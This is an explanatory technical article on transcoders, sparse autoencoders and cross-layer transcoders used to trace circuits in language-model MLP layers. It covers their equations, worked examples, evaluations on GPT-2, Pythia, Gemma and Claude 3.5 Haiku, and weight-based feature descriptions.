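# Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer replacement models

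## Features, MLP layers and the difficulty of tracing circuits

Researchers train transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders to stand in for parts of a neural network, usually a large language model, so that they can trace how the network computes its outputs. A transcoder imitates a single layer. A crosscoder describes several layers, or several networks, with one shared set of units. A cross-layer transcoder reads the network's state at one layer and predicts what that layer and the later ones compute from it. All three are sparse, meaning that only a few of their many units are active on any given piece of text, so a person can hope to examine each active unit.

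Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer replacement models are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers in this field look for circuits, small parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic hoped that such work would help explain the safety problems of current language models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. They made progress on attention layers, one of the two kinds of layer in a language model, but very little on the other kind, multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Transcoders are an attempt to reverse engineer MLP layers.

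### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Writing $x$ for the stream at one token, a block of the network does two things in turn:

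$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction of the next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream can be split exactly into the contributions of earlier parts. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix and "writes" by adding a vector back. The strength of the connection between two distant layers is therefore the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Layer normalization complicates this because it rescales the stream before each read by a factor that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues folded everything in layer normalization except this rescaling into the neighbouring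 weights.

Attention layers move information from one token to another. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK part) fix where the head looks, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ (the OV part) fix what it carries over from there. The split has visible consequences. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes "in" and "at" look back to "keep", and its OV part, on finding "keep", raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV part has no access to the word that did the looking, so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and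 colleagues found such errors frequently.

The split also lets a researcher run the model once to record the attention weights $A$, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so the researcher can follow every path by multiplying matrices. This analysis does not explain why each head attended to the tokens it did.

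No such trick works for the MLP, which treats each token separately and has a nonlinear function in the middle:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Each neuron has one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, using its row as the weights, applies $\sigma$, and adds its column to the stream, scaled by the result. The simplest $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero; GELU is a smoothed version. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

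Many newer models use a gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, among them SwiGLU:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\left(\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot Vx\right), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each hidden unit outputs the product of two values computed from the stream. This layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two. To keep the parameter count equal, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model with a 768-dimensional stream, and the gated versions still predicted held-out text slightly better. The developers of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

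### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are poor units for explaining an MLP because most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was present only rarely,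 it stored additional ones at oblique angles. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare properties seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Superposition also may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, because Bricken's group found them even in models with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur.

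If the meaningful directions outnumber the neurons, one has to search for them. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one place, and train the SAE to reproduce each activation vector $x$ using as few hidden units as possible. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder and the decoder are

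$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and the training loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

with $S$ a penalty on non-sparse solutions and $\lambda$ its weight. Each hidden unit is a feature (some papers say "latent"). Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it reads and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ the direction it writes. Bricken's group applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, training SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors. Most of the features they examined made sense to a human reader. Whether networks are in some deep sense made of such features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, they left open.

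The choice of $\sigma$ and $S$ affects how accurately an SAE estimates feature activations. The original recipe uses ReLU and the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations. L1 gives a smooth signal for training, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Take one feature with a unit-length decoder direction whose correct activation is $z$. The loss $(z-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = z - \lambda/2$, so the SAE systematically underestimates the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and used a TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit on average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

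JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan's group at Google DeepMind, gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. Values below $\theta$ become zero and values above it pass unchanged. Suppose four features have encoder values 5, 0.4, 0.3 and −1, and only the 5 reflects something real. ReLU keeps the first three. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would set the two small ones to zero, but it would also reduce the 5 to 4.5. JumpReLU with $\theta = 1$ returns 5, 0, 0, 0. Ordinary training gives $\theta$ no gradient, because a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes the output, so the group used an approximate gradient in a narrow window around $\theta$. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs matched or beat TopK at equal sparsity, and human raters found the features about equally easy to interpret.

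### Measuring a sparse approximation

Three numbers recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Lower L0 generally means higher FVU, so a fair comparison holds one of them fixed. Even then, a good score doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by keeping a separate feature for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it.

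The third measure is how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when the approximation replaces a component's activations and the rest of the network runs as usual. This catches errors that are small in FVU but affect something the network depends on. Some papers instead report the share of the loss "recovered" relative to a network with that component set to zero, which can make the approximation look better than it is. When Gao's group at OpenAI put a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale. By the group's preferred measure, though, the resulting network predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

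### Why the link between two features keeps changing

SAEs give readable features at many places in a network, but it is hard to trace which features before an MLP layer cause which features after it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explained why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. SAE features tend to be dense combinations of neurons, so an earlier feature can affect a later one through thousands of neurons at once, each applying its own nonlinearity.

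The tool for stating the problem precisely is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs at a given point. For a ReLU layer it has a simple form, a sum over the neurons that are active on that input:

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active at}\ x} w^{\text{out}}_i \left(w^{\text{in}}_i\right)^\top$$

The weights never change after training, but the list of active neurons does, and the Jacobian changes with it.

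A layer with three neurons is enough to see the effect. Let A and B be two features before the layer, with activations $a$ and $b$, and let $c$ be the activation of a feature C after it:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 3), \quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(2b - a)$$

$$c = 2n_1 + n_2 + 2n_3$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Active neurons | $c$ | Slope of $c$ in $a$ | Change in $c$ if A is set to 0 |
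|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $n_1$ | 4 | +2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | $n_2$, $n_3$ | 10 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | $n_1$, $n_2$ | 8 | +3 | −4 |

Feature A has the same activation in the top two rows, yet it promotes C in one and suppresses it in the other, only because B differs. The average slope is about +1.3, which matches none of the three inputs. A common shortcut estimates A's contribution by multiplying its activation by the slope. In the bottom row this gives 4 × 3 = 12, but setting A to zero lowers $c$ by only 4, because neurons switch on and off between $a = 4$ and $a = 0$ and the slope at $a = 4$ doesn't reflect those changes.

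In a real model, the researcher has no formula for the computation and must work from prompts. Dunefsky et al. give the hypothetical example of finding, on one input, that a feature for Polish surnames matters for some feature after the MLP. Experiments on that input cannot show whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature fires on other inputs without activating the later one. Averaging over many prompts obscures what happened on each. The MLP's slopes change abruptly with ReLU and gradually with smooth activation functions such as GELU. Gated layers complicate tracing further because a hidden unit multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its slope in each reading depends on the other. The link between two features therefore changes even when no unit switches on or off.

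The weights specify the MLP layer completely, so a list of every neuron between A and C would describe their connection exactly. But the list would have thousands of entries for each pair of features. To get a shorter one, Dunefsky's group used a transcoder, which replaces the MLP with a wider layer that has few active units.

An SAE and a transcoder look almost alike, but an SAE describes what a set of activations contains, while a transcoder describes how a layer computes one set of activations from another. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) wrote that he had underappreciated how large a change this was. "When one models representation, much can be forgiven," he wrote. An SAE's features may be an awkward basis for following the computation, but if they are understandable and reconstruct the activations, they are a valid account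 of what is there. A transcoder is also meant to describe how the layer gets from input to output, and that description can be wrong even when the outputs agree. Just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps, a sparse model can closely match a layer on ordinary text using a calculation the layer does not perform, and the two may then diverge on unfamiliar text. A low FVU or a small rise in loss therefore doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the transcoder and the layer to perform the same calculation.

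## Transcoders in place of single MLP layers (2023–2024)

Like an SAE, a transcoder has a wide, sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Several groups had this idea within about a year. In 2023 Li, Marks and Mueller published a code library for training sparse models, and the post introducing it, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, described an experimental option called "MLP stretchers". They reasoned that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so one could try to build that larger model one layer at a time. In the post's example, they trained a sparse model to approximate an MLP with 512 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 512 outputs.

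In January 2024 Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah proposed the same thing in "Predicting Future Activations", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which the team asked readers to treat as preliminary. In May, Ge, Zhu and colleagues used the name "transcoder" in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They trained one for every MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, as part of a method for tracing circuits.

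A month later Dunefsky and colleagues evaluated transcoders against SAEs on three language models. They described the two earliest proposals as unexplored. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits Dunefsky and colleagues with the first rigorous evaluation.

### The equations

A transcoder computes its output in two steps:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

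Here $x$ is the vector that the MLP receives at one token, with $d_{\text{model}}$ entries, and $z(x)$ lists the feature activations. As in an SAE, each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction one feature reads from, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes to. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per feature, which usually acts as a threshold that the feature's reading must exceed for it to activate. The transcoder adds the fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ for every input. The number of features, $d_{\text{features}}$, is usually far greater than $d_{\text{model}}$.

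The training loss is that of an SAE with an L1 penalty, except that the target is the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error and the second is the L1 penalty, whose weight $\lambda_1$ the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda_1$ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation of the MLP. Training changes only the transcoder, using pairs of inputs and outputs from the language model's MLP.

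Ge and colleagues used a transcoder without $b_{\text{dec}}$, which simplifies the later circuit analysis. The L1 penalty shrinks activations in a transcoder as it does in an SAE, so after training they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder, along with a scaling factor for the activations, on reconstruction error alone. They also deleted features active on fewer than one token in a million, arguing that these mostly respond to particular tokens in particular contexts and are of little use for understanding a circuit's structure.

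Ge and colleagues considered the objection that a transcoder replaces one network of two matrices and a nonlinearity with a bigger one of the same form. They argued that the nonlinearity does no great harm if it acts on units that a person can interpret. An MLP's nonlinearity acts on neurons, which may not correspond to anything readable, while a transcoder's acts on a sparse set of features. In a transcoder, the direct connection from an earlier feature to a later one is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights.

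### A small example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a transcoder with three features:

| Feature | Reads | Threshold ($b_{\text{enc}}$) | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $-1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 2 | $(0, 1)$ | $-1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 3 | $(1, 1)$ | $-3$ | $(0, 1)$ |

Let $b_{\text{dec}} = (0.5, 0)$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. For the input $x = (3, 1)$, the activations are

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2, \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0, \quad z_3 = \text{ReLU}(4 - 3) = 1$$

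and the output is

$$\text{TC}(x) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) + (0.5, 0) = (2.5,\ 1)$$

Suppose the real MLP gives $(2.3, 1.4)$ on this input. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.3$, and the loss is 0.5. Switching feature 3 off would reduce the penalty by 0.1, but the second output would fall from 1 to 0 and the squared error would grow by 1.8. Training therefore keeps the feature. If $\lambda_1$ were above 1.8, switching it off would lower the loss.

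Now suppose the input is $(1, 3)$ and the MLP again outputs $(2.3, 1.4)$. The transcoder also outputs $(2.5, 1)$ again, but this time feature 2 has activation 2 and feature 1 is off.

An SAE trained on the MLP's output cannot distinguish these two cases. Its input is the vector $(2.3, 1.4)$ both times, so its activations are identical and describe only what the layer wrote to the residual stream. The transcoder has two features that write in the same direction, one for each input pattern that leads to it, so its activations show which pattern was present. To get that information from the SAE, a researcher would have to trace back through the MLP's neurons, whose effects vary with the input.

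An SAE on the MLP's output can be used only after the MLP has run, because it compresses that output, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP and has to produce the output itself. Since this task is harder, one would expect the transcoder to be somewhat less accurate.

### How well transcoders imitate single layers

To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on one layer each of GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters) and two open Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). They trained each SAE and transcoder on 60 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with 32 features per residual stream dimension. They varied $\lambda_1$ to get different levels of sparsity.

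They then measured the language model's next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens with each transcoder in place of the MLP, or with each SAE's reconstruction in place of the MLP's output. The lower and upper reference points for the loss are the untouched model and a model in which the MLP's output is always its average over the data, so that the layer no longer responds to its input. The table gives approximate losses from the published curves, in nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms).

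| Model | Layer (counting from 0) | Features | L0 covered | Loss, from untouched model to averaged MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 8 | 24,576 | up to 140 | 3.60 to 3.68 |
| Pythia-410M | 15 | 32,768 | up to 250 | 3.32 to 3.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15 | 65,536 | 10 to 70 | 3.10 to 3.17 |

In all three models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better at equal sparsity, although they had been expected to do worse. Their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The group also rated features without knowing which kind of model each came from, and found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features.

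This is good evidence that a transcoder is no worse than an SAE by the usual measures, but weaker evidence that it is better. The researchers lacked the resources to search fully for good training settings. They chose the learning rate by testing transcoders, used the same rate for the SAEs, and acknowledged that other settings might have put the SAEs ahead. The trend with model size is based on one layer from each of three models, and every run used the same random seed.

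The test is also limited because making a whole MLP layer unresponsive raises the loss by only 0.1 nats or less, presumably because the other layers carry on much as before. All the differences between good and bad replacements have to fit within that range. One Pythia-410M transcoder with an L0 of 44 had a loss of 3.35, which looks very close to the original 3.32, but on the table's scale the model loses roughly a third of what the layer contributes. An SAE with an L0 of 48, which the group had trained on the same layer's inputs for the blind rating, had a loss of 3.36.

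### What the imitation misses

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that, judged by this loss, transcoders are about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, and that the remaining error may hide key information. They did not compare the errors of the two methods, so transcoders and SAEs may lose different information even though their scores are similar.

Some of their case studies give an idea of what can be lost when transcoders replace MLPs. They trained transcoders for every layer of GPT2-small and examined individual features in layer 8 by reading the circuits that lead to them. One feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. On the text "(Leisman, 1976;" its activation was 12.5 in the original model and 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. The feature still responded to the semicolon, and a comma after the name made almost no difference in either version, but the accumulated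 errors of eight transcoders had reduced its activation by more than half.

Another feature responds to the word "caught", mainly as a participle:

| Text | Activation in the original model | Activation with earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

In the original model the first activation is almost 25 times the second, but with transcoders it is less than twice as large. The circuit still picks out the word but loses much of the grammatical distinction. These are a few sentences in one small model, so they don't show how common such losses are. But this kind of error would barely affect an average over millions of tokens, because a mistake about one word's grammatical role rarely changes the next-token prediction much.

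Even a transcoder with no error on the training data might not compute its output in the same way as the layer it replaces. In GPT2-small, the MLP has 3,072 neurons, while the transcoder has 24,576 features and eight times as many weights. The sparsity penalty also forces the transcoder to use few features at a time, a constraint the MLP was not trained under. And the loss depends on the MLP only through its output, so the transcoder is not trained to match the MLP's intermediate steps.

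In the earlier example, suppose the MLP computes its first output as $|x_1 - x_2| + 0.3$, which takes only two ReLU neurons, one for each sign of the difference. This gives 2.3 at $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, as assumed above, close to the transcoder's 2.5. If the training text produces only these two input pairs, the problem never shows up in the loss. But at $(3, 3)$ the MLP's first output is 0.3, while the transcoder's is 4.5 because its features 1 and 2 are both active. A researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that the layer detects two patterns separately and adds the results, when it actually measures how much the two inputs differ.

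## Reading circuits from a transcoder's weights (2024–2026)

Once transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, a researcher can calculate how strongly two features are connected without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the formula from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Take feature $j$ in an early layer and feature $i$ in a later one. Let $d_j$ be the direction that feature $j$ writes, $e_i$ the direction that feature $i$ reads, and $b_i$ the later feature's threshold. While the later feature is active, its activation is $e_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $x$ is the stream that reaches its layer. The dot product $e_i \cdot x$ splits into one term for the token's embedding and one for each earlier layer. With a transcoder's features in place of the early MLP, and its constant vector left out, that layer contributes

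$$e_i \cdot \text{MLP}(x') \approx \sum_j z_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i)$$

where $x'$ is the early layer's input. Feature $j$ contributes its activation $z_j$, which depends on the text, times $d_j \cdot e_i$, which does not. Between two SAE features, the second factor would include the MLP's changing Jacobian.

Take the earlier problem of a feature C that responds to a Polish surname on one text. Let C read $(1, 2, -1)$ with a threshold of $-3$, and suppose that only three earlier features affect it:

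| Earlier feature | Writes | Connection to C | Activation × connection, text 1 | Activation × connection, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | $(2, 1, 0)$ | 4 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0 |
| English surnames | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 3 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Place names | $(0, 0, 2)$ | −2 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |

The contributions add up to 4 on text 1 and 5 on text 2, so C's activations are 1 and 2. We can tell from the connection of 3, without running an experiment, that English surnames also promote C.

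A feature's contribution still differs from the effect of removing it. The Polish feature contributes 6 to C on text 1, but removing it would only lower C's activation from 1 to 0. The formula also leaves out layer normalization. Dunefsky's group estimated its scale from the activations and multiplied it in. This scale affects all direct contributions to a feature equally, so their relative sizes stay the same.

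### Paths through attention, and back to the tokens

A feature can also depend on earlier tokens, through attention heads. A head that attends from token $t$ to token $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$ contributes

$$A_{ts}\; e_i \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_s) = A_{ts}\,\big((W_O W_V)^\top e_i\big) \cdot x_s$$

The right-hand side has the form of a feature that reads the direction $(W_O W_V)^\top e_i$ at token $s$. As before, the researcher can take the dot product of this direction with what any earlier feature writes. Suppose a head copies the first coordinate of the stream into the second and drops the rest. Through this head, C reads $(2, 0, 0)$, and the English-surname feature has a connection of 2. If that feature has activation 2 at the earlier token and the attention weight is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 to C. The method holds the attention weights fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did.

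The same calculation works for the token embeddings, the first vectors in the stream. Multiplying $e_i$ by the embedding matrix scores every token in the vocabulary by how much it directly activates the feature. Dunefsky's group calls these scores the feature's "de-embedding". For one feature in layer 0 of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. A feature in a later layer often has no clear de-embedding, but a researcher can read the de-embeddings of the layer-0 features most strongly connected to it.

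To test how much they could learn this way, the group studied nine randomly chosen features in layer 8 without seeing the text of any prompt. They could use activations and circuits on numbered prompts, and anything they could calculate from the weights. In seven cases they also ignored which layer-0 features were active, since those would have revealed many of the words. They identified the citation feature from layer-0 features whose top tokens were semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. By their own grading, five of the nine guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One wrong guess was that a feature responds to biology as a subject of study, when it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. The other was for a feature that received most of its input through attention heads, where the group found connections harder to interpret.

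### The "greater-than" circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behaviour in 2023, found that the MLP in layer 10 is important, and analysed it neuron by neuron. Dunefsky's group applied transcoders to the same layer. From a single prompt, they also identified layer 10 as important, and found that its features received their input through one attention head in layer 9.

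They then ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. They used only the weights to compute which layer-0 features connect to these through the layer-9 head. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens of those layer-0 features, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. To see how the layer-10 features affect the prediction, they multiplied the directions these features write by the model's final matrix. The three features that varied most respond to years in a certain range, and they raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

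The group also compared how well small numbers of transcoder features and neurons could describe the layer. They kept only the $k$ features that varied most and set the rest to zero, then did the same with neurons, for $k$ up to 100. They measured performance as the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the same or earlier years. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made the result much worse, perhaps because it raised the scores of all years about equally. After seeing this drop, the group also plotted the results without that feature. The transcoder never matched the full model, and it had many more units to choose from than the MLP. The features give a much shorter description of the layer than the neurons do, but the group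 claimed only that the layer may work approximately this way.

### Weight interference

For most features, the list of strongest connections is less tidy. Because the directions in a transcoder overlap, almost every pair of features has a nonzero connection. In GPT2-small, a layer-8 feature connects to about 197,000 features in earlier layers, and they all share a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If the directions were random and of unit length, a typical connection would be about 0.04, but the largest would reach about 0.16 by chance. Many of these pairs never fire together on real text, so their connection has no effect on the model, however large it is.

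Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, called this problem interference. They worked at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers, so their connection between an earlier feature $s$ and a later one $t$ adds up everything $s$ writes before $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

In an 18-layer research model, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its largest connections to features with no clear relation to games. Raw weights like these were often harder to interpret than graphs of the model's computation on a single prompt, which include only the few features active on that prompt.

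One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features fire together. The group used

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and the averages run over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of $s$, counting tokens in proportion to how active $t$ is. Suppose $t$ has activation 2 on ten tokens and is off elsewhere. If $s$ has activation 5 on eight of those ten and a connection of 0.3, its weighted connection is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A feature with a connection of 2 that never fires together with $t$ gets zero.

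With this weighting, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense, and the clearest ones from the raw list, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed. But many connections with tiny raw weights also rose to the top, so the ranking depended heavily on which features occur together in the chosen text. The weighting also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably keeps $t$ off never fires with it. Its weighted connection is therefore zero, even if it has a large effect on the model.

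$V_{st}$ also leaves out attention, because it covers only what one feature passes to another through the residual stream at the same token. The group could in principle calculate a separate connection for every attention head, but to use these connections they would have to know what each head attends to and when. Information can also pass through several heads in a row.

### Addition

The other remedy is to study a small domain and ignore every feature outside it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least ten of the prompts. They could describe each feature completely on this task by plotting its activation for every pair of numbers. Most connections among the remaining features then made sense.

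Some features detect a property of one of the numbers being added, such as ending in 6. "Lookup table" features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features respond to properties of the answer, such as ending in 5, and receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Parallel paths estimate the size of the sum, and the model combines both kinds of information to select the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found similar rules of thumb in neurons.

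The lookup step is necessary because of how features compute. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a weighted sum of its inputs. If it receives the two numbers separately, its values $h$ must satisfy

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

A feature that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

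These weights belong to the transcoder, so the group checked one case, 36 + 59, by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit did not change, as expected if a separate path estimates the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. These results support the separation into paths, but they don't confirm every detail of the weights.

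Most subjects have no complete list of inputs to plot. When the group labelled the addition features from ordinary text alone, they made many errors, such as mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

### Descriptions from weights and circuits

Researchers usually describe features by giving a language model the texts on which each feature fires and asking what they have in common. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to get descriptions from the weights instead. Their method, WeightLens, keeps only connections that are extreme outliers and then checks them:

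1. For each feature, compute the de-embedding and keep the tokens whose scores stand out by at least 4 standard deviations (4.5 for the two newer models they studied).
2. Find the features in earlier layers with outlying connections to it, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

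The check removes much of the interference. In Gemma 2 2B, one layer-20 feature fires on forms of the word "all", but its top de-embedding tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strong connection to a layer-18 feature that does have "all" among its top tokens led to the right description. The check can also discard true connections. A feature for Python plotting code had a strong connection to one for words such as "plots", but "plots" without surrounding code did not activate the Python feature.

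WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Meta's open model Llama 3.2 1B. The group scored the Gemma descriptions on clarity and purity, using a language model as the judge. Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, and purity measures whether the feature fires mainly on text that fits the description. Averaged over the ten layers reported, WeightLens scored 0.63 on clarity, against 0.46 and 0.50 for two methods based on activating texts. Its purity was lower, at 0.54 against 0.65 and 0.67, because a list of tokens misses other contexts in which a feature fires.

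For features that depend on context, the group built CircuitLens. It collects texts that activate a feature, uses the attention formula to find the earlier tokens that contributed, and hides the others. It then groups the texts by the features and heads involved, and a language model describes each group. One layer-12 feature seemed to fire on unrelated nouns until the group saw which tokens contributed. These were earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this" and "former", which suggests that the feature marks things already under discussion. The following scores are averages over the same ten Gemma layers, but they come from a different set of features:

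| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens tokens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, strongest activations only | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Activating texts only (MaxAct*) | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Circuit information made the descriptions much clearer with the same amount of text. All the methods scored between 0 and 0.15 on whether changing a feature moves the model's output in the direction the description implies. The descriptions therefore predict when a feature fires much better than they predict its effect on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the scores are low because the model's other components compensate for a change to any single feature.

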